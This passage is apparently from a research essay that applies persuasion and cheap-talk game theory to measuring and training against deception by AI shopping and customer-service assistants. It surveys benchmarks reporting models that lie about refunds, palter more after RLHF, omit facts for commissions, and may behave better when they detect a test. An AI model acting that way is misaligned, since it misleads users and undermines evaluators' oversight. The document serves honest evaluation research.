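Silence appealed to senders partly because they could deny having known the color. In a second experiment, the researchers told senders that the receiver would later find out whether the segment had been visible. The share who deceived by silence fell from 54% to 45%, which was no longer significantly different from the share who lied directly. The two experiments took place seven weeks apart, so comparisons between them are less secure than comparisons within each one. Partial truths remained about 11 points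 more common than direct lies.

Alempaki and colleagues conclude that receivers took messages at face value. Receivers in all four groups expected about the same amount of deception, so the researchers reason that they should have guessed red equally often. But the numbers on the wheel don't support this step. Let d be the fraction of senders who deceive when they see blue. Then

P(red | "The segment is RED") = 6 ÷ (6 + 8d)

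P(red | an evasive message) = 5 ÷ (6 + 8d)

If d is 0.6, the probability of red is 0.56 after the direct statement and 0.46 after an evasion. A perfectly rational receiver who expected 60% of senders to deceive would therefore guess red after the direct statement and blue after an evasion. Correct reasoning could explain at least some of the greater success of direct lies.

The comparison between partial truth and silence is better evidence of credulity. A rational receiver would infer the same odds from either message, because the same hidden segments produce both. Receivers already knew that red was more likely on the wheel as a whole, yet they guessed red significantly more often after reading this than after silence. The remark about a product's good ratings could work similarly, by directing attention to a fact that favors buying.

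In a simulation that matched all the senders with all the receivers, both players earned less when the segment was red in the groups with silence and feigned ignorance than in the other two. Receivers distrusted these messages even when a sender really didn't know the color, so the sender lost money for the same reason that an untested laptop sells for less than it is worth.

### Tests that the buyer never hears about

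So far the sender's evidence has been fixed, but a company can often gather more and publish only what it likes. Drug companies must register some trials in advance, but can run others after a drug's approval without registering them first. Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee disclosure. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which about 41% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

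In Dai and colleagues' model, the sender publicly chooses a first test, and everyone sees the result. The sender then privately learns how many further tests it can run, which they call its type or capacity. It runs as many of these as it wants and decides which results to disclose. The receiver sees nothing of the tests the sender does not disclose.

In their main example, the receiver has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. These could be the sender's commissions when a shopper buys nothing, a basic version of a product or a premium version. The shopper buys nothing if the chance that the product fits is below 1/3, the premium version if it is above 2/3, and the basic version in between.

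Suppose again that 30 of every 100 products fit. If the assistant could commit to running no further tests, its best first test would pass all 30 products that fit and 60 of the 70 that don't. A product that passes would then have a 30/90, or 1/3, chance of fitting, which is just enough to sell the basic version. The assistant would earn 2 on each of 90 products, an average of 1.8 across all 100. With full disclosure, it would sell the premium version to 30 shoppers, for an average of 0.9.

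Suppose the assistant can secretly run a second test that shows for certain whether the product fits. If the result is good, the assistant discloses it and the shopper buys the premium version. If the result is bad, the assistant says nothing, and the shopper may still buy the basic version. As long as shoppers still buy when the assistant says nothing, the second test can only help the assistant.

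But shoppers can work this out too. If half of the assistants can run the second test, those assistants will prove that 15 of the 30 good products fit. That leaves 75 products with only the first result, and 15 of them are good. Each now has a 0.2 chance of fitting, so shoppers stop buying them. Dai and colleagues prove that when the shopper thinks the assistant is equally likely to have no extra test or one, no equilibrium gives the assistant the full 1.8.

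Shoppers' suspicion harms an assistant that has hidden nothing only because the assistant can't prove it has hidden nothing. It could prove this if shoppers knew exactly how many extra tests it could run. If they knew it could run one, for example, it could run a worthless test, such as tossing a coin, and publish the result. Shoppers would then know it had no test left to hide.

### Credible beliefs and Theorem 1

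The suspicion arises when the sender could gain by disclosing more. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender would not prefer to reveal any of the states the receiver considers possible. In the example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible, because proving that the product fits would raise the assistant's commission to 3. A belief of 0 is credible because the receiver has ruled out the good state, and a belief of 2/3 or more is credible because the assistant already earns the most it can.

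Their Theorem 1 applies when the sender always wants a higher action and higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver. It has two parts:

- If the best committed test produces only credible beliefs, the sender can earn its full commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever receivers think about its capacity.
- If that test produces at least one non-credible belief, there is a range of views about the sender's capacity for which every equilibrium pays the sender less, by at least some fixed amount.

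The proof of the second part compares senders with different capacities. A sender with one more test than another can copy the other's strategy, then use the extra test to reveal the state and publish the result only if it helps. It must therefore earn more than the other sender, by an amount that depends on how often non-credible beliefs come up. If the receiver thinks many different capacities are reasonably likely, these increases would add up to more than the largest possible payoff, so the sender can't earn its full commitment payoff.

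The original shopping example falls under the first part. Suspicion that the assistant runs secret tests protects shoppers only when further proof would help it sell them something more. Here it would not, because every sale pays the assistant the same and shoppers already buy whatever it recommends. The assistant can therefore still sell 30 bad products along with the 30 good ones, even if shoppers are suspicious.

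Dai and colleagues find that if there is no limit to how many tests the sender might have run, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the start. Receivers assume that any gap in the evidence hides the worst result still possible, much as shoppers do with the laptops when unravelling is complete.

These results assume that receivers believe proof when they see it, even if they didn't expect it. In independent work from 2025, Arieli and Stewart use a weaker kind of equilibrium that doesn't require this, and find that the sender can still get its commitment payoff in many of the same settings.

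Two assistants can behave identically in this model even if only one is hiding something. Suppose a product passes the first test and the shopper buys the basic version. An assistant that ran a second test and withheld the bad result gains 2 from the shopper's ignorance. One that couldn't run a second test knows only what the shopper knows, so it gains nothing this way. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need a record of which tests each had run.

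### When nothing can be verified

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the harder case of cheap talk, in which the sender can prove nothing. Suppose θ is how powerful a laptop the shopper needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The assistant knows θ, and the shopper chooses a laptop with power a. Their payoffs are

shopper: −(a − θ)²

assistant: −(a − θ − b)²

The shopper wants to buy exactly what they need, while the assistant wants them to buy a little more. The bias b measures how much more, and we set it to 0.12.

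The assistant can't credibly tell the shopper exactly what they need. If the shopper believed every number, an assistant that saw 0.30 would say 0.42. If the shopper responded by subtracting 0.12, the assistant would add another 0.12. But a vaguer message can be credible, because the assistant could then exaggerate only by naming a much higher category.

Suppose the assistant says only whether the shopper's need is below or above some boundary t. A shopper who hears "below" buys the midpoint of that range, t/2. One who hears "above" buys (1 + t)/2. When the need is exactly t, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would sometimes use the wrong one near the boundary. Its ideal purchase, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two actual purchases:

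t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 1/4

so t = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.12, t is 0.26. The lower range, or cell, has a length of 0.26 and the upper one a length of 0.74. Shoppers buy 0.13 or 0.63.

The same reasoning works with more than two cells. At each boundary, the distance up to the next purchase is half the length of the upper cell, and the distance down is half the length of the lower one. For the assistant to be indifferent, each cell has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N cells, the lengths add up to 1 only if the first has length

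[1 − 2bN(N − 1)] ÷ N

This must be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. When b is 0.12, that expression equals 0.48 for two cells and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two cells. If b is 1/4 or more, the assistant can't credibly convey anything.

Each shopper's average loss is the sum of the cubes of the cell lengths divided by 12, and the assistant's is larger by b². The table shows both losses for the most informative equilibrium at each bias, calculated from Hasani Balyani and colleagues' formulas.

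| Bias | Cells | Shopper's loss | Assistant's loss | Assistant's loss under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

There is always a less informative equilibrium, in which the shopper ignores the assistant and buys 0.5. The shopper's average loss is then 0.0833, so even two vague categories are much better than no information.

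### Who gains from the vagueness

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender using its best policy never does worse than under full disclosure, but a sender that cannot commit does worse here at every positive bias. With a bias of 0.12, the assistant loses 0.0496 on average, compared with 0.0144 if the shopper knew their own needs, so its average gain from the shopper's ignorance is −0.0352. Vagueness makes the shopper's purchases less accurate without raising their average, and the errors make both sides worse off. The assistant would commit to telling the truth if shoppers could be sure that it would do so.

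It still profits in some states. The next table shows four of them.

| Shopper's need | Purchase | Assistant's gain from ignorance | Shopper's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.0128 | 0.0064 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | −0.0297 | 0.1089 |
| 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | −0.1377 | 0.0729 |

The assistant gains whenever the shopper buys too much power, provided the excess is less than 0.24. This happens when the need is below 0.13 or between 0.39 and 0.63, which is 37% of the time. These cases count as exploitation under the combined test of regret and gain, even though the assistant would on average prefer the shopper to know everything.

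When the need is 0.30, the assistant truthfully says that it is above 0.26, and the shopper buys far too much. The false message "below 0.26" would have led them to buy 0.13, which is closer to what they need. By Sobel's measure of damage, the true message is therefore harmful whenever the need is between 0.26 and 0.38. The assistant gains nothing in this range, since the shopper buys more than even the assistant wants. The assistant would also have preferred to be more precise, though a shopper who looked only at the bad purchase might blame the assistant's greed.

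Requiring the assistant to be truthful wouldn't remove the vagueness. Sobel shows that any equilibrium of this game can use either true but imprecise statements, such as "you need at least 0.26," or systematic exaggeration that the shopper knows how to discount. The purchases are the same in both cases.

By Sobel's definition, whether the vague statements are deceptive can depend on how the shopper would interpret messages the assistant never sends. If the shopper would take any unexpected remark to mean one of the two usual messages, the assistant can't convey anything more precise, and neither message is deceptive. But if the shopper would take an unexpected remark to mean that they need no power at all, an assistant that sees a need of 0 could use such a remark to convey exactly that. It says "below 0.26" instead because it prefers a purchase of 0.13 to one of 0. That message is now deceptive,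 even though the assistant says the same words and the shopper buys the same laptop as in the first case.

Both sides would do better if the assistant could prove its claims, for example by showing a record of the programs the shopper uses. A skeptical shopper would assume the lowest need consistent with any vague evidence. The assistant wants to sell more power, so it would always prefer to prove the exact need. This process, called unravelling, would reduce the shopper's average loss from 0.0352 to zero and the assistant's from 0.0496 to 0.0144.

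### What the receiver thinks the sender knows

Whether an omission misleads therefore depends on what the receiver believes about the sender's evidence and its policy for disclosing it. Those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose every laptop has a certificate, but shoppers think the laboratory missed half of them. They will pay $175 for a grade C laptop when the assistant doesn't disclose its grade, and there are no untested laptops on which they underpay to offset this. If shoppers instead think every laptop has a certificate when half don't, they will pay only $100 for an untested laptop worth $200 on average, so the assistant loses even though its silence is honest.

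A sender with bad news therefore has reason to seem poorly informed. Alempaki and colleagues cite research which found that consumers are less skeptical of company managers with a reputation for being uninformed. An assistant could similarly benefit if users thought it rarely looked up reviews or test results when it always did.

One remedy is to ask the sender directly what evidence it has, as Alempaki and colleagues recommend for settings like job interviews. If a shopper asks whether a laptop has a certificate, an assistant selling an untested laptop can say no and charge $200. An assistant selling one with a C has to admit to the certificate, refuse to answer or lie. If it never lies, the shopper can treat a refusal as an admission, and unravelling works again.

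But people do lie about what they know. In the experiment, senders who had seen blue claimed not to know the color about as often as others falsely said it was red. The receiver couldn't disprove the claim of ignorance even after learning the color, but discovered a direct lie as soon as they were paid. Asking an assistant what it knows is therefore most useful when someone can check the answer against a record of what it had looked up.

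## Measuring the counterfactual in language models

An evaluator can create such a record in advance by writing the assistant's private information into a file. For the shopping assistant, the file might list whether each product fits the shopper, how buyers rate it and what commission it carries. The evaluator puts the file in the model's prompt, gives the shopper only the ordinary product page and lets the two talk. Because the evaluator wrote the file, they can later give the shopper the same information.

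This allows two comparisons. The evaluator can show the shopper the file after the advice and see whether the choice changes. Or they can tell the assistant beforehand that the shopper already has the file, and see whether the advice changes.

### Showing the receiver the file afterwards

In the first comparison, the evaluator records the advice and the shopper's choice, then shows the shopper the file and lets them choose again. The shopper's regret is their payoff from the second choice minus their payoff from the first. The assistant's gain from ignorance is its payoff from the first choice minus its payoff from the second. If the assistant recommends 30 good products and 20 bad ones out of 100, a shopper who trusts it will reverse 20 purchases after reading the file, so regret and gain from ignorance both average 0.2 per product.

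The calculation covers lies, selective truths and silence because it doesn't depend on how the assistant misled the shopper. The evaluator can also catch lies that don't change a purchase, such as the one about the local workshop, by asking what the shopper believes about each item in the file before showing them the file.

People may also change or keep their choice for reasons unrelated to the file. Some stick with their first choice to look consistent, while others take a second question as a hint that they got the first one wrong. The evaluator could have a control group reread the product page instead of the file, then adjust for how often that group switches. If a language model plays the shopper, the evaluator can instead restart the conversation from just before the decision and insert the file, so that no earlier choice can influence the new one. Because a model's answers vary from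 run to run, the evaluator should run each version, with and without the file, many times.

### Telling the model beforehand

For the second comparison, the evaluator adds a sentence to the assistant's prompt stating that the shopper has read the file. This turns the literal test into an experiment but does not fix its faults as a standard of honesty.

The comparison is more useful for finding out why an assistant gave bad advice. Suppose shoppers bought 20 products that didn't fit. If the assistant misread the file or praises every product regardless of fit, it should make the same mistakes with informed shoppers. If it tells informed shoppers that these products don't fit, its false recommendations depended on the other shoppers not knowing that.

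Shkolnikov designed an experiment along these lines, in which a model writes a report to a manager, Amy, about a trade that relied on inside information. Depending on the prompt, Amy has no independent record of the trade's origin, a partial record that shows when the trader opened the position, or a complete record that also names the source. A model that hides only what Amy can't check should still conceal the source when she has the partial record. Some prompts add an unrelated sentence about quarterly figures, to measure how much the report changes just because the prompt is longer. Yes-or-no questions test whether the model understands what Amy knows.

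### Redundancy and the risk of exposure

An honest adviser also says less to someone who already knows the facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found this pattern in an audit of six models that gave advice on quitting smoking. All except GPT-5.5 gave fewer key facts to self-described experts than to self-described novices. The paper cautions that the experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, but none of the models had anything to gain by hiding the facts from either group.

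Redundancy makes an assistant less likely to mention an unwelcome fact to a shopper who already knows it, while concealment makes it less likely to mention the fact to one who doesn't. These effects can cancel out when the evaluator compares the informed and uninformed versions, so the evaluator should also run both without a commission. The figures below are invented.

| How often the assistant says that a product doesn't fit | Shopper hasn't read the file | Shopper has read the file | Change |
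|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Commission | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

Without a commission, the 30-point drop reflects redundancy. With one, redundancy should have caused a similar drop, but the rate rose by 15 points. If the commission doesn't change how much the assistant repeats itself, it accounts for the 45-point difference. False statements are easier to interpret, because redundancy may explain why an assistant leaves out a fact but not why it asserts the opposite.

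Telling the assistant that the shopper has the file also tells it that the shopper could catch it lying. The evaluator could isolate the effect of this risk by adding a version in which the shopper will read the file only after the sale is final. A lie would still make the sale, but the shopper would discover it afterward. If the assistant is honest in this version too, the risk of exposure may be enough to explain its honesty toward informed shoppers.

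The model may also detect that it is being tested, since a customer who has read a company's confidential file is unusual. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it does so in both versions, the difference between them will shrink and the evaluator will underestimate the problem. A partial remedy is to make the versions equally plausible. For example, one could say that the customer has read the confidential file, and the other that the customer has read the returns policy.

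Other researchers have used paired prompts to study incentives rather than the receiver's knowledge. *DecepEval* (2026) presents 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. These additions increased deception across nine frontier models, even in those that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

### Knowledge in the prompt and in the weights

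These comparisons work because the evaluator can add the file to the prompt, remove it or give the receiver a copy. The evaluator can't do this with what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Suppose the model learned in training that a kettle catches fire, but the file doesn't mention it. If the model recommends the kettle, a shopper who reads the file will still buy it, and the measured regret will be zero. The evaluator has no list of everything the model learned, so can't make the shopper fully informed. Using invented products reduces the problem but rules out testing the model on much of what people ask about.

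Asking the model what it knows is only a partial solution. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another, but a prompt can change a model's beliefs. A model prompted to adopt a different identity may come to believe that it has that identity, rather than lie about its own. Questioning a model in several different ways often reveals what it believes, but not if the model tells the same lie each time.

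Even when the information is in the prompt, the model may overlook or misunderstand it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that first checks for this. A customer-service model sees a policy and a customer's record, and answers a neutral question, such as whether the company owes this customer a refund to their card. The same model then talks to the customer, with private instructions that favor keeping the money but don't tell it to lie. The researchers score the model for deception only on cases where it answered the neutral question correctly.

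The 18 models differed widely. With distrustful customers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 50%, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive alone, but in 88% when instructed to deny the refund and invent a reason. The neutral question makes ignorance a much less likely explanation for a false denial, but it doesn't cover other false claims, such as an invented fee. The researchers assess those by comparing them with conversations that have no conflicting incentive.

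### The choice of receiver

The first comparison measures the receiver as well as the model. In KnownLieBench, a language model plays the customer, who can always look up the policy but is less likely to do so if they trust the company. The 11 models that lied most did so in about 38% of cases at every level of trust, but the share of their lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. An evaluator who measured only the customers' losses could wrongly conclude that the models had become far less honest.

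Cheng and You found similarly large differences between receivers when they measured how far a persuader could move an opinion on a seven-point scale. After one message from DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, Mistral 7B's opinions moved by an average of 1.48 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.23. The human check on whether belief changes looked reasonable used transcripts with the Llama model, the more resistant of the two.

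With Llama as the receiver, three rounds of conversation were much more effective than one. DeepSeek-R1's average gain rose to 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter persuader's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38. These gains are measured from the receiver's initial opinion, so they don't measure how much the persuader gained from the receiver's ignorance. The claims come from online debates, and usually no file could settle them. To run the first comparison, an evaluator would need questions with checkable answers.

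Two language models may also interpret the same words differently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models announce their moves before playing repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting differences in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

Simulated receivers can also be too trusting. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain when only one side has the relevant information, and another model scores them from 0 to 4. The informed sides scored about 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, and the uninformed sides about 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 is neutral. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version, almost never lied in KnownLieBench. Honesty in customer service may therefore not carry over to haggling, where people also expect some bluffing.

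An evaluator can avoid relying on a single receiver by calculating how both a credulous shopper and one who knows the policy would respond to the same recorded messages. The comparison shows how much the result depends on trust, but it doesn't replace testing with people.

### Numbers that are false but decodable

The cheap-talk benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues shows how much the choice of receiver can matter. The prompt gives a model the state (a number between 0 and 1) and both sides' payoffs, and asks it for one short message to the receiver. As in the laptop example, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, while the model's stated payoff is highest when the action exceeds the state by the bias b.

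The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. They used five levels of bias and three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximize the model's own payoff, and one with a statement that honest communication was important. With 200 states for each combination, the models produced 4 × 5 × 3 × 200 = 12,000 messages.

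To measure how much the messages reveal, they divided the states into 20 equal ranges and calculated

information = [H(state) − H(state | message)] ÷ H(state)

H is the average surprise of learning which range the state is in, before or after hearing the message. The score is 1 if the message always reveals the range and 0 if it reveals nothing. In the equilibrium with a bias of 0.12, the sender says only whether the state is above or below 0.26. This reveals about 0.8 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the range, so the score is 0.18.

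The models revealed far more than they would have in the most informative equilibrium at every positive bias. The last two columns describe the line that best fits the numbers in their messages, with each number roughly equal to the intercept plus the slope times the state.

| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in equilibrium | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
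| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.007 | 0.999 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.994 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.077 | 0.968 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.130 | 0.904 |

The slope is close to 1 and the intercept is close to the bias, so the models mostly reported the state plus the bias. If a shopper needs a laptop with a power of 0.30 and the bias is 0.12, an assistant that did exactly this would say 0.42. That is false as a statement about what the shopper needs, but a shopper who knows the policy can subtract 0.12 to get 0.30.

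The next table compares the average losses of two shoppers who hear such a report with those in the most informative equilibrium. It omits the small effect of the upper limit on laptop power.

| | Shopper's loss | Assistant's loss | Assistant's gain from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper believes the number | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Shopper subtracts the bias | 0 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Most informative equilibrium | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | −0.0352 |

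The assistant exploits the credulous shopper, who buys exactly what it wants, while the other shopper hears the same message and loses nothing. Yet even the credulous shopper does better on average than a rational shopper in the equilibrium, because a consistent exaggeration of 0.12 does less harm here than having only two vague categories.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that, within this task, the incentive to mislead "is, for now, not being exploited." But they calculate the receiver's response with a statistical model fitted to other messages and their true states, so that receiver has in effect learned the sender's policy. If the receiver instead took the number literally, the sender's most profitable lie would be to report the state plus the bias.

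The models may not have been lying, though. Over 98% of the messages contained a number, but the prompt didn't say what a number should mean. A bare "0.42" could be a claim about what the shopper needs or a suggestion about what to buy. An evaluator could settle this by asking the model to complete the sentence "The state is…"

The wording of the prompt had little effect on how informative the reports were. The difference between the payoff and honesty prompts was 0.037 in one analysis and −0.022 in another. But this measure can't show whether the honesty prompt made the numbers more accurate, because a report that is always 0.12 too high can be as informative as an exact one. To check accuracy, we would need to compare the intercepts for the two prompts.

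The results also depend on how the messages are interpreted. When the researchers used a text-analysis method that couldn't recover the value of a number, the information score fell to 0.30 or below, and the messages looked about as informative as in the equilibrium, or even less so. Their main planned measure, which counts the categories a sender seems to use, also worked poorly. It found about two categories at every bias, even at zero, where the models revealed nearly everything.

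In a separate check, each model had to state both sides' ideal actions. Claude got all 15 questions right, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama only 1. Llama may therefore have been repeating the number in the prompt without understanding the game. Excluding Llama hardly changes the overall result.

A model that reveals information in this game may still break its word in another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in games where each player announces a move and then chooses one privately. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models didn't choose the promises they broke.

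### A persuader that describes its own policy

In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's policy before the conversation starts. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model describe its policy as part of its argument. In the paper's example, a car seller tells the buyer there is an 80% chance the seller will lie if the car is bad. The buyer can then use Bayes' rule to decide how much to trust the seller's description of the car.

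One version of the persuader shows its calculations, and another makes the same argument in everyday language. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader and the probabilities and payoffs supplied, receivers accepted 98% of proposals from the first and 83% from the second. They accepted 58% and 56% from two persuaders that didn't describe a policy. The receivers were models ranging from GPT-5 to some with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest tended to accept too readily.

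Part of the effect seems to come from the appearance of mathematics. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on both sides, receivers who had been briefed on Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct, 75% when they were irrelevant to the decision, and 56% when they were wrong. He and colleagues also asked 25 AI researchers to compare the messages. They preferred messages that described a policy 63% of the time, and some said the calculations gave a sense of authority even if they hadn't checked them. The human readers tended to favor the everyday version, while AI judges favored the calculations.

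The main weakness is that nothing makes the persuader follow the policy it describes. The shopping assistant could claim to recommend only three in seven of the bad products, just few enough that a shopper would still buy, and then recommend them all. Its description is also cheap talk, and the most persuasive description is the same whatever the assistant actually does.

An evaluator can measure a persuader's policy by running it on many good and bad products and counting how often it recommends each kind. The policy-disclosure test should then use the measured policy, not the one the persuader described.

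### Paltering in "Machine Bullshit"

Liang and colleagues studied whether paltering became more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They used a simulated marketplace in which the assistant has a possibly incomplete table of product features and the shopper sees only prices. They varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted.

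| What the assistant's table shows about the feature | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The model's estimated beliefs changed less than its claims did, which suggests that it had become less likely to report its beliefs accurately rather than more confused about the products.

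Paltering in the marketplace increased by 57.8% after the training and also became more harmful. The researchers compared the quality of shoppers' decisions with and without each kind of misleading language, holding the others fixed. Before training, paltering lowered the shopper's payoff by 0.49 on their scale, about as much as unverified claims did (0.58). After training, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and unverified claims by 0.53. An evaluator who counted only unsupported claims would have missed the most harmful change.

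Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index," equal to 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 1 when the model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs. It is near 0 both for an honest model and for one that always says the opposite of what it believes, and the sign of the correlation distinguishes the two. The index doesn't detect an assistant that praises a product's ratings and says nothing about fit, because the assistant makes no claim about fit to compare with its beliefs.

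The researchers used an AI judge to label paltering. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with each other, so individual labels are uncertain. In further tests on models from around 2024, paltering also increased when the prompt asked the assistant to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests.

### Counting what an answer leaves out

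Some recent models show little deception in tests designed to detect it. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which puts agents under pressure while they carry out tasks with software tools, the judge found few cases of deception by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5 among the runs where it reached a decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. But a model that rarely deceives on such a test may still withhold information. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers avoided disclosing their private information about 47% of the time but posed as a different type of buyer only 1% to 4% of the time.

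Abdulhai and colleagues warn that counting deceptive statements misses deception by omission, and that measuring the listener's beliefs makes the result depend on who is listening. The speaker looks more deceptive if the listener overreacts to small cues and less deceptive if the listener is stubborn. In KnownLieBench, about 88% of the lies in disputes over security deposits also involved leaving something out, but the main score requires a false statement that the judge can quote.

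AI judges may overlook omissions even when nobody intends them to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a judge that a company used to check AI-written clinical notes. The judge's instructions excluded missing information from what counted as an error. The paper compares this wording with one that dropped the exclusion and another that told the judge to flag clinically significant omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, recommends scoring answers against a list of critical actions instead of relying on a judge's general impression. A private file can serve the same purpose, since the judge can check item by item which facts the assistant disclosed.

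*Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses a similar checklist to test whether a user's stored preferences cause a model to drop information that is critical to a decision. Two judges grade each answer, which counts as a silent omission only if both agree that a particular critical item is missing and neither thinks the answer signals that something was left out. This makes the measure cautious, but it doesn't show why the model left the item out. To find out whether a commission caused the omission, an evaluator would have to run the same cases with and without the commission.

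A checklist can also miss steering that happens before the recommendation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a synthetic shopping test, the assistant chooses which questions to ask. It might ask only about battery life because the sponsored laptop has the best battery, although the shopper cares more about weight. The system that makes the final recommendation doesn't know about the sponsorship and can follow the shopper's answers faithfully and still pick the wrong laptop. Showing the shopper the file would reveal this, because they know how much weight matters to them and could compare all the laptops on it.

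Users can sometimes get the missing information by asking for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a request, about thirty tokens long, for a neutral comparison table. The request made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer across ten open models and eliminated them in the OpenAI models tested, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. These models are old, but the result suggests that it would be useful to add such a request to the paired design. If an assistant readily provides a fair comparison when asked, it already had the information, and a shopper who didn't think to ask made a worse choice because they lacked it.

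## Training models so that ignorance does not pay

An assistant that can give a fair comparison may have learned in training to give one only when the shopper asks. Models of Bayesian persuasion take the sender's payoff as given, since nobody can change what the sender wants, such as a prosecutor's desire for convictions. But the developer of a language model chooses what to reward, and can try not to reward the model more when the receiver is ignorant.

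### Rewarding accurate beliefs

One option is to pay the shopping assistant for accurate beliefs instead of sales. After the conversation, the developer asks the shopper how likely the product is to fit. If the shopper answers q, the assistant's score is

−(1 − q)² if the product fits, and −q² if it doesn't

The best possible score is 0, which the assistant gets when the shopper is certain of the truth. This scoring rule is proper, which means that someone who thinks the probability is p expects the best score from reporting p. Reporting q gives an expected score of −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(p − q), so the expected score rises until q reaches p and falls after that.

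Now suppose the shopper knows the assistant's policy, so their belief p is also the true share of products that fit among those that get the same message. The assistant's average score at that belief is

v(p) = −p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This function is convex, with a minimum of −0.25 at p = 0.5, and rises to 0 at either end. A sender with a convex payoff does best with full disclosure.

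The same is true of every proper scoring rule. For any fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p, because it is p times one number plus 1 − p times another. Since the rule is proper, v(p) is the height of the highest of these lines at p. Suppose a message splits the belief p into x with probability t and y with probability 1 − t. The line that is highest at p has the same average height across x and y as it has at p, and v is at least as high as that line at both points. Therefore

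v(p) ≤ t × v(x) + (1 − t) × v(y)

Giving the shopper more information can't lower the assistant's average score, so no policy does better than revealing everything.

The table compares this score with a commission of 1 per sale. The last two columns show what happens if the developer pays the commission and adds the score with a weight of 1 or 3.

| Policy | Commission | Squared-error score | Commission + score | Commission + 3 × score |
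|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.63 |
| Recommend all good products and 3/7 of the bad ones | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Recommend all good products and 2/7 of the bad ones | 0.5 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without advice, every shopper's belief stays at 0.3, which gives a score of −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21. When the assistant recommends 3/7 of the bad products, 60% of shoppers end up with a belief of 0.5. The rest are certain of the truth and score 0, so the average score is 0.6 × −0.25 = −0.15.

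With the score alone, the assistant no longer needs to commit to a policy. Once it knows that a product is bad, it scores best by making the shopper certain of that. The score also works with credulous shoppers. An assistant that recommends everything to them averages −0.7, much worse than it would score by saying nothing.

The scoring rule needs to be proper when the assistant itself is unsure. Suppose the developer rewarded the assistant with the probability that the shopper gives to the truth. An assistant that thinks a product has a 0.6 chance of fitting would expect a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it left the shopper at 0.6, but 0.6 if it made them certain that the product fits, so it would learn to sound surer than it is. With the squared-error score, it expects −0.24 from giving its honest estimate and −0.4 from conveying false certainty.

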